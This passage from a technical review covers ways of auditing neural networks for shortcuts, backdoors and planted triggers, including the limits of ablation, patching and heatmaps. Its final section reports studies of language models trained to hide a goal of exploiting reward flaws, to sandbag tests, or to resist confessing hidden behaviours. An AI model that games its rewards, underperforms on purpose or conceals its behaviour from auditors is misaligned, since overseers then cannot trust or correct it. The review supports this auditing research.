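They checked the prediction on models they had not used for fitting, comparing the head with two alternatives. One was a classifier trained on general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, and the other used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. The table gives the AUROC for picking out the models that followed the nesting rule.

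| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 85 | 73 |
| General attention statistics | 88 | 75 |
| Training settings only | 95 | 54 |

If an auditor has sibling models with the same settings and knows which rules they follow, the settings alone predict better than anything inside the model. Attention is more useful when the settings are new, but an AUROC of 73 still means many mistakes. A predictor that chooses between counting and nesting also cannot flag a third rule, such as the one based on the opening bracket.

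The second task was turning English statements into questions. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where only moving the main auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Li and colleagues studied 79 language models with about 19 million weights each, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. This time they looked for an attention head that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 percent of ordinary sentences.

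Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 percent mostly followed the main-verb rule. The reported figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models did, or 67 percent, so finding the head raises the probability only from 67 to 76 percent. Not finding it is more informative, since only about 8 of the other 20 models followed the rule.

In both experiments, the researchers knew far more than most auditors would. They knew the two candidate rules, worked out what kind of attention would suit one of them, and could test the idea on many models with known behaviour. They acknowledge that larger models may be harder to analyse this way, because each head matters less. For the biographies, an auditor could check whether any heads attend mainly to pronouns, but would need other classifiers with known rules to learn how well this predicts reliance on gender.

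The presence of an attention head can also predict which rule a model follows even when the head doesn't help the model follow it. Li and colleagues replaced the attention weights in the bracket models with equal weights for all earlier positions. Some models had heads that consistently gave more attention to positions with too many closing brackets, and these models followed the nesting rule less after the change. Others had heads that switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended. These models followed the nesting rule more after the change, so the heads had been reducing use of the rule that their presence predicted. In the question task, equalizing the attention weights of the relevant heads made almost no difference.

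On ordinary bracket strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on the test strings. Li and colleagues think the models may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs. An auditor who tried the intervention only on ordinary strings would have seen almost no change in average accuracy and could have wrongly concluded that these heads didn't matter.

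## Checking that a suspected cue drives the output

Some of the attention heads that Li and colleagues examined predicted a model's rule without helping the model follow it. Any cue that turns up in a probe, a feature list or a comparison of models may likewise have no effect on the output. To find out, the auditor has to change the cue and check whether the output changes.

### Three ways to change the cue

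The most direct way is to edit the input. The auditor takes the biography of a female nurse, changes "she" to "he" throughout, and compares the scores. If *s* is the logit for "nurse" minus the logit for "professor", the *total effect* of the edit is

*T* = *s*(edited text) − *s*(original text)

The edited biography needs no new label, because changing the pronouns doesn't change the person's job. The score is more informative than the predicted class, because an edit that lowers *s* from 8 to 1 shows heavy reliance on pronouns even though it leaves the predicted class for this biography unchanged.

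The model may rely on gender even when *T* is small, since first names and words like "née" still reveal it. Some cues, such as the make of an ultrasound scanner, are also hard to edit in the input. In both cases, the auditor can intervene on the activations instead.

Ablation switches off the unit or direction that seems to carry the cue. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that setting it to zero is arbitrary, because zero isn't necessarily neutral for the rest of the network. Auditors can instead use its average value, its value on another input, or the constant that reduces the model's accuracy least.

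In *activation patching*, the auditor runs the model on a donor text, saves the activation, and inserts it while the model processes the original text. If the original is a female nurse's biography, the best donor is the same biography with the pronouns changed. A male professor's biography differs in both gender and profession, so copying all of a layer's activations from it changes the answer whether the model relies on gender or profession. If the auditor can't edit the original, they can copy only the component along the suspected gender direction from the professor's biography, but they must then assume that this direction carries no information about profession.

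| Test | If the score changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the cue in the input | The model uses the edited words or pixels | Other traces of the cue may be enough |
| Ablate a unit or direction | The output depends on something it carries | The model can do without it while the rest is intact |
| Patch from an input that differs only in the cue | The patched part can pass the cue on to the output | Other parts may still do so |

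### Two units with the same cue

Suppose two units both carry gender, with *u*₁ = *g* and *u*₂ = 0.9*g*, where *g* is +1 for women and −1 for men. The classifier's score is

*s* = 6 clip(*u*₁ + *u*₂) + 2*p*

where *p* is +1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and clip limits a number to the range from −1 to 1. The table gives the score after each intervention. A positive score means "nurse", and an auditor with only ambiguous data sees only the first column of scores.

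| Intervention | Female nurse | Female professor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| Set *u*₁ to 0 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Set *u*₂ to 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Set both to 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Give *u*₁ a man's value | 1.4 | −2.6 |
| Give both a man's value | −4 | −8 |

An auditor who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that gender contributes at most 0.6 of the 8 points, and would pass a classifier that labels every female professor a nurse. A gradient-based method such as TCAV would measure no sensitivity to gender, because the units sum to 1.9, where clip is flat.

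Patching a single unit reveals the problem because it moves *u*₁ from 1 to −1, twice as far as setting it to zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the usual kinds of ablation as different doses of one intervention. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that patching any one of several redundant parts can reverse a decision even when ablating any one of them cannot.

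Patching can also miss redundant units. If two units were each 1 for women and 0 for men, and a 1 in either were enough to produce the model's answer for women, inserting a man's 0 into one unit while the model processed a woman's biography would not change the answer. Inserting a woman's 1 while the model processed a man's biography would change it. If the woman's biography is the clean input, the first patch is what *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls *noising*, and the second is *denoising*. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that noising alone could not fully recover such either-or structures, and that adding denoising gave more complete results.

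Language models also compensate for ablations. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later parts of several models partly made up for ablated attention heads, though imperfectly and noisily. The remedy is to ablate suspected components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by removing those already known to matter and then ranking the rest. In GPT-2 small, adding the components it found to a partial list reduced a measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.18, while adding random components instead gave 0.50.

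### A direction that carries both cue and concept

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and flag a sound model as relying on a shortcut. Suppose the last layer receives (*g*, *p*) plus a little noise, and the classifier's score is 4*p*, so it ignores gender. If the auditor estimates a gender direction from only the ambiguous biographies, where *g* = *p*, the result is (1, 1)/√2, an equal mix of gender and profession.

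Removing that direction changes a female nurse's activations from (1, 1) to (0, 0), leaving only noise. Accuracy on the ambiguous biographies falls from about 100 percent to 50, and the auditor concludes that the classifier relied on gender. But the accuracy of a classifier with the score 4*g* would also fall to 50 percent, so the test can't distinguish the two classifiers. Vitry and colleagues may have had this problem with coloured digits, where removing suspected colour concepts lowered accuracy.

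Editing the pronouns helps because it moves the activations from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which changes 4*g* by 8 points and leaves 4*p* unchanged. If the pronouns can't be edited, the auditor should check on other text whether the direction responds to profession among people of the same gender. Comparing with the removal of a random direction doesn't help, because a random direction would carry little of either property.

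### Where shortcuts sit in a deep network

An auditor must also decide which layer to test. The best evidence on this is the localisation study by Tsoy and Konstantinov, which used a kind of intervention during training. They divided each network into six blocks and trained two copies in parallel from the same starting weights. They trained one copy only on clean pictures, in which the cue was unrelated to the class. The other copy shared some of its blocks, and they trained the remaining blocks on the same pictures with the cue matched to the class. Every block therefore had the same amount of training and could adapt gradually to its neighbours. They also ran the reverse experiment, starting from a network trained with the cue.

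A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 photographs misclassified 4.3 percent of clean test images, while one trained on photographs with a prominent digit in the corner as a cue misclassified 25.3 percent. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided this extra error among the network's blocks in two ways. For *encoding*, they trained more and more blocks on clean pictures, starting from the input, and measured how much of the extra error disappeared at each step. For *forgetting*, they trained more and more blocks with the cue and measured how much of the extra error appeared. The table shows each block's share, along with the corresponding figures for CelebA portraits, where gender was the cue for blond hair.

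| ResNet-18 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, digit | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Encoding, gender | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| Forgetting, digit cue | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Forgetting, gender cue | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

As in the general pattern, shallow layers encode the cue and deep layers lose the concept, but "shallow" is relative here. All four network designs encoded gender mostly in the block just before the final layer. The dataset and the design together explained more than 80 percent of the variation in where encoding happened.

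Testing blocks one at a time gave contradictory estimates of their importance. In the digit experiment, training only block 5 on clean pictures removed 66 percent of the extra error, but training only block 5 with the cue produced 5 percent of it. The six single-block figures add up to 144 percent for encoding and 11 percent for forgetting. A block's importance depends on what the other blocks have learned, much as with the two gender units.

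An auditor without clean training data can't repeat the experiment, but it shows what an audit of one layer can miss. An early layer may come before the network has computed the cue. Even when the final layer was trained on clean pictures, about 24 percent of the extra error from the digit cue remained. A null result therefore applies only to the layer tested, so the auditor should repeat the test at several depths.

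### Activations that no input produces

Ablation and patching can also put a network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a class's activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin, the points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc. They found that three common methods produced unnatural activations of this kind, including mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes.

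Departures from natural activations are harmless if later layers don't respond to them. But in a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, adding the average difference between the classes' activations changed the classification of one class-B input to A only by activating a unit that was inactive for every natural input. The intervention changed the output as expected but gave no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

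When the training data is ambiguous, the test has to create activations that differ somewhat from those produced in training. For example, changing the gender encoded in the activations for a nurse's biography to male creates a combination that no training biography contains. The auditor therefore can't simply reject unfamiliar activations.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching a single direction can go wrong. Their example is a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden units and then an output *y*:

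*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)  and  *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The output equals *x*, and all of it comes through *h*₃. The unit *h*₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit *h*₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes *h*₃, from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction carried the input, because the difference in *h*₁ between the two inputs causes the patch to activate *h*₂.

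The same effect can make a classifier that ignores gender appear to use it. Let *h* = (*g*, 0, *p*), with the same output formula, so the score is *p*. A female nurse has *h* = (1, 0, 1) and a score of 1. Patching in a man's value along the same direction gives (0, −1, 1) and a score of −1, which means "professor".

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence about two people by naming the one who receives something from the other. They looked for a representation of the order of the names using *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired output. Patching one direction inside a middle layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while patching all the activations there increased it by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that could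 not affect later layers, the reduction shrank to 13.5 percent. They could also find such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

### Replies and controls

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that useful representations often include a part that later layers ignore. They test the removal of that part on *h*₃, the unit that actually carries the signal in the three-unit network. Patching what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct unit.

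That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it, as patching along a direction normally requires, gives an output of 5 for both *h*₃ and the misleading direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the right one. So neither version of the test works in this tiny network, where only one direction affects the output. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where many directions affect the output.

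Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a part that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Both sides accept that a patch can have effects that the layer as a whole doesn't have in normal use. This matters more to an auditor than the dispute over the name, because an audit is about normal use.

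The most useful control is to patch the whole state at the same place, using the same donor. In the sound classifier example, this changes *h* from (1, 0, 1) to (−1, 0, 1) and leaves the score at 1, which exposes the mistake. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of the whole-state patch. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

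Training a direction to have a large effect favours such parts. On film reviews, a DAS direction just before the output of a small Qwen model moved the answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire review did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the total effect instead. They also suggest patching the whole state together with one other part of the layer, which helps when two places carry the same information. Their check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction is the right one. In the original three-unit network, for example, the misleading direction and the whole state both give 5.

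Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream and checking which parts of the model write to and read from the direction. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested other safeguards by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed exactly which interventions depended on them. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes came mainly through the more visible kinds of planted pathway.

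Measuring how far the patched activations were from natural ones didn't identify these cases. Two common distance measures had AUROCs of 21 to 46 on the pronoun task, where chance is 50. A better test limits each later unit to its range in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUROC was 82 to 100 when the pathways pushed individual units outside their usual ranges, but only 39 to 70 on the three larger models when they didn't. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions looked suspicious. This is reassuring, but the check would have missed nearly all pathways that keep individual units within their usual ranges.

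For the biographies, the natural ranges would have to come from varied text. If they came only from biographies of male professors and female nurses, a unit that properly responds to male nurses would look like a hidden pathway.

### Side effects that ambiguous data hide

Even a well-chosen edit can have unwanted effects that may not show up on the ambiguous biographies. Suppose the original score is 6*g* + 2*p*, and an edit adds *c*(*p* − *g*). Every ambiguous biography has *g* = *p*, so the added term is zero and the score stays the same, but the score for a female professor changes by −2*c*.

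| Edit | New score | Female nurse | Female professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6*g* + 2*p* | 8 | 4 |
| *c* = 4 | 2*g* + 6*p* | 8 | −4 |
| *c* = −2 | 8*g* | 8 | 8 |

One edit repairs the classifier and the other removes its last use of profession, but accuracy, loss and confidence on the ambiguous data are the same for both. Grant and colleagues call changes that appear only in some contexts *dormant behavioral changes*, and note that ruling them out would require testing every context.

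With ambiguous biographies, the auditor can still repeat the pronoun edit after an ablation. If the ablation removed gender, that edit should no longer move the score, but replacing words about nursing with words about teaching still should. These edits break the link between *g* and *p*, so they would distinguish the last two rows of the table.

The auditor can also test a cue without editing the inputs, by using natural variation in its strength. Some biographies of female nurses contain many gendered words and others hardly any. If biographies with more gendered words score higher than others that describe the job similarly, the classifier probably uses those words, and a successful ablation should flatten the trend. This is weaker evidence than an edit provides, because longer biographies may contain both more gendered words and more of whatever else raises the score.

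Fitting a new final layer after the ablation shows whether the activations still predict the label, but not whether they do so through profession or leftover traces of gender. To check for broader damage, the auditor can compare the language model's predictions on unrelated text before the ablation, after it, and after removing randomly chosen features that are equally active. A large loss on this text after the ablation suggests that the ablated direction carried more than the cue.

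## How often audits succeed when the answer is known

People who audit real models seldom find out whether their verdict was right. To measure how often audits succeed, researchers therefore use models whose shortcuts they already know. They plant a cue in the training data, train some models on that data and others on clean data, and test the models directly to confirm which ones follow the cue. Then they check whether an audit method can tell the models apart. Flagging a cue-trained model is a hit, and flagging a clean one is a false alarm. Both rates matter because a method that flagged every model would have a perfect hit rate.

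The tests differ a lot in what the auditor knows at the start. Some provide the name of the cue or images that contain it, which removes the hardest part of a real audit.

### Explanations of cue-trained image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognise ten breeds of dog. In the contaminated training sets, one class came with a cue: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

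To confirm that a network *f* had learned the cue, they took images that it did not already assign to the cue's class *j*, added the cue, and counted how many it now assigned to *j*:

spurious score = P( *f*(*x* with cue) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

A network counted as cue-trained if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The comparison is therefore between networks that rely very heavily on a cue and networks that rely on the cues hardly at all.

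They tested four methods that produce heatmaps from gradients, and compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity. It is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Three comparisons matter to an auditor:

- *Known cue* compares the cue-trained network's heatmap for an image with the cue against an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
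- *Cause for concern* compares the heatmaps of cue-trained and clean networks on images without the cue, which may be all that an auditor has. A high value is bad, because the faulty network looks normal.
- *False alarm* compares the same networks on images with the cue. A high value is bad here too, because the clean network looks faulty.

The table gives the hand X-ray results for two of the four methods, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients as it works back through the network.

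| Comparison | Tag, plain gradient | Tag, guided | Blur, plain gradient | Blur, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was present but did not reveal the blur, even though the researchers knew what to look for. They also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it, so an auditor could not tell from a bright patch over the tag whether the network used it. On dog photographs with a tag, the plain gradient's similarity to the ideal cue-only map was 0.71 for cue-trained networks and 0.76 for clean ones.

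The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no warning when the cue is unknown, but 0.37 is weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps did differ. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much the maps of two clean networks differ.

TCAV did better. It measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the auditor supplies. When the researchers supplied the cue itself, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised no false alarms for clean networks. But when they supplied only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would check, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of cue-trained and clean networks were not significantly different. They also tried a version that uses segments of the images as concepts, so the auditor doesn't have to think of the cue. It isolated the tag in only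 a quarter of the images and did not work for stripes or blur.

The last method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked images for cue-trained networks had it too. However, a common quality check for such rankings measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the right class. That share rose when the network relied on a cue, so an auditor using this check would have trusted the faulty network more.

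### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

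| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Cue-trained model, not told | Clean model, told | Cue-trained model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led participants who had not been told about possible cues to reject the cue-trained model. Each type of explanation lowered that model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. With influential training images, the clean model also got a 3, so these made participants more cautious about both models. With heatmaps and TCAV, the clean model scored one point higher than the cue-trained model.

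Among participants who knew about possible cues, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. The heatmap group still gave it a 3. This is the most relevant result for anyone who plans to rely on reviewers to notice problems from explanations, although specialists working in their own field might do better.

### Replacing the person with a trained classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable verdict on similar methods. They asked whether explanations contain any information about reliance on a cue, whether or not a person could see it:

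1. For each cue, train 100 networks with it and 100 without it, starting from different random weights.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of network each explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 networks of each kind. Its accuracy is the score, and 50 percent is chance.

The networks classified simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores on two datasets, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional objects.

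| Explanation | Images | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Flat | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Heatmaps | Three-dimensional | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential training images | Flat | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Influential training images | Three-dimensional | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | Flat | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| Extracted concepts | Three-dimensional | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

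Every score is above chance. On the three-dimensional objects, the classifier was at least 98 percent accurate even with heatmaps of images that had no cue and came from classes unrelated to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person.

They also show that the similarity measures used by Adebayo and colleagues can miss large differences in heatmap quality. They constructed one set of perfect heatmaps, which highlighted the cue exactly when the network used it, and another set of pure noise. The cause-for-concern value was 0.991 for the perfect heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, while their own score was 82 percent and 51 percent, respectively. A small patch has little effect on similarity averaged over a whole picture, even if that patch contains the cue.

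This criticism applies to the heatmap measurements of Adebayo and colleagues but not to their user study, which didn't use the similarity measure. The two papers disagree mostly because Adebayo and colleagues asked what people notice, while Cardozo and colleagues asked what a classifier can learn from 140 networks labelled as cue-trained or clean. The cue was the same in training and testing, so it was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier.

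An auditor would have to train such a collection of networks, which requires guessing the cue. The method would be much more useful if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could recognise reliance on noise, but Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cue. For now, an auditor who doesn't know the cue and has only one network should expect results closer to those of the user study.

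### Comparing a suspect network with clean ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested a procedure that doesn't require examples of cue-trained networks. They trained 12 reference networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds, and gathered 24 networks with altered training. For an image *x*, let *z* be the suspect network's visualisation and *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ those of the reference networks. The anomaly score is

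*A* = (average distance from *z* to the *z*ᵢ) / (average distance between two *z*ᵢ)

The distance is designed to match human judgements of how alike two images look. A network counted as detected if its average *A* over 50 ordinary test images was higher than that of all 12 reference networks. A thirteenth clean network should pass this threshold about 1 time in 13, if its score is comparable with the others.

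Four of the altered networks were trained on image sets in which 100, 50, 30 or 10 percent of the images had the class number printed in the corner. Six more had backdoors, three were trained without images of one class, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces.

| Method | Cue-trained, of 4 | Backdoored, of 6 | Missing class or blurred faces, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 0 |
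| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 1 | 6 | 0 |

One of the methods produces caricatures, which are synthetic images that excite a layer in the same way as a given photograph, and the others produce heatmaps. The methods detected between a quarter and all of the cue-trained networks, depending on the method, and the one that did best on these networks did worst on backdoors. An auditor who didn't know which fault to expect would not have known which method to trust. The remaining ten networks had more drastic changes, such as training on heavily distorted images, and the methods detected nearly all of them. But most of those networks were also visibly less accurate on ordinary test images, so an auditor would have noticed the problem without any visualisation.

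Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the anomaly score was higher for images on which the network behaved abnormally. For the cue-trained networks, these were images with a printed number. They used 40 such images and 40 normal ones. With samples of that size, an AUROC between 40 and 60 can't be distinguished from chance, and 32 of the 44 AUROCs for these networks were in that range, counting each layer used for caricatures separately. The AUROC for integrated gradients was 77 to 85 for three of the networks but 42 for the one trained only on images with a number. Images without a number were probably unusual for that network too, so its heatmaps may have been odd for both kinds.

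The researchers designed both tests to be easy and consider failures more informative than successes. Real models differ from any reference set in design and training settings, which would make a suspect network harder to pick out. Training 12 clean reference networks also requires data without the cue, and once they are trained, it may be simpler to use one of them instead of the suspect network.

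### Heatmaps that highlight unused cues

The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found have since proved to be a general problem with heatmaps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three datasets. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in the first dataset, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first dataset relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 92 to 79 when it was no longer correlated with the label.

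They then measured how much importance five heatmap methods gave to the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained at least 45 percent of the variation, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3 percent. Even networks that had never seen a watermark in training appeared to rely on it. The heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network.

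Clark and colleagues tested the heatmap method that had revealed the source tag on horse pictures, using the same settings. Their result doesn't overturn that finding, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed the tag's effect by editing the pictures. But it means that the evidence for the finding comes from those edits, which the heatmap only gave a reason to try.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a speech emotion classifier trained on recordings to which the researchers had added coughs as a cue. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In one example recording, though, the explanation for a model trained without the added coughs also gave the cough some importance.

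### Finding planted triggers in image networks

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, looked for something closer to a backdoor. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network so that 12 triggers each produced a particular wrong class. For example, the network learned to label pictures containing a fork as "cicada". The triggers were small patches, everyday objects, or styles applied to the whole image, such as a jaguar-skin texture.

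One study used nine methods that synthesise or search for images that the network assigns to the wrong class, and showed these images to 1,000 people. Each person picked the trigger from eight options, so chance accuracy was 12.5 percent. No single method got people above 50 percent, and none worked for style triggers. Visualising the output unit helped more than visualising the inner units that contributed most to it. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best result, though not by a significant margin. In a separate test of 16 heatmap methods on images that contained the trigger, most did little better than an edge filter, if at all.

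In a competition the following year, one entry beat the earlier best of 49 percent, according to *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Entrants could also try to name four secret triggers without a list of options. The five entries got 15 of 20 answers right, and two of them named all four triggers. One of those two compared the altered network with an ordinary ImageNet network and ranked named concepts by how much more sensitive the altered network was to them. This is a good result for weights-based auditing, but the method needed a clean network for the same task.

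Everyone in these tests knew that there was a trigger to find and which class it produced. Neither test included an unaltered network to see how often people would name a trigger that wasn't there.

### Naming cues in sound classifiers

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used language models to describe possible cues. They chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips in which the target sound always came with its companion, and another on clips without the companion. Four of the five classifiers trained with the companion sound did significantly worse when it was absent, so these four had learned a shortcut. The exception was the classifier for dogs and clocks.

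The procedure treats the classifier as a black box. It silences or masks short segments of a clip to see which ones affect the output, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model then extracts the recurring concepts for each class and keeps those that at least three of the six models agree on.

The procedure clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For the bird classifier, whose cue was wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which an auditor would have had to check by listening. It did not mention clocks for the dog classifier, and the researchers count no false alarms.

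That count depends on what qualifies as a false alarm. For the clean applause classifier, the procedure also listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", and more models agreed on "beep" than on "applause". Bolaños and colleagues traced "beep" to music in the clips that the masking had cut short, and "explosion" to a burst of clapping mistaken for one. They could ignore the rest because they knew the planted cue was laughter, but an auditor who didn't know the cue would have had to investigate each one.

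The clean classifiers' clips also seem to have contained no companion sounds. If so, the procedure could not have named laughter by mistake. Running the clean applause classifier on clips with laughter would be a better check, particularly given the findings on watermarks. The dog classifier provides some evidence of this kind, because the procedure did not name the clock even though the training clips contained one.

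### Language models with hidden behaviours

Similar tests exist for language models, but the planted behaviour is usually one that the model conceals, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. A concealed behaviour isn't quite the same as a shortcut, but in both cases the auditor has to find an unwanted rule without knowing what it is.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it. They asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate, and three found it. We can't determine from this result how much access to the model's internals helped, because the investigation also used prompting techniques. One technique makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.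 In another 2025 exercise, teams limited to prompting could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with an AI agent to measure what each tool adds. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained some on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then used a weaker or a stronger method to stop them from disclosing it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

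With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tools used prompting, with a second language model to write many varied prompts:

| Tool added to chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, without chat formatting | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's message | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words supplied | No | 51.6% |
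| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The five internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering, helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points with models that had the stronger training. Averaged over all four kinds of model, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Much of the loss came from honesty steering, because steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated those faults. Without honesty steering, the other internal tools raised success by about three points on average.

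Internal tools found some behaviours that chat had missed. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance, so the agent asked about it. With either of two prompting tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model, so finding the behaviour did not require access to the model's internals.

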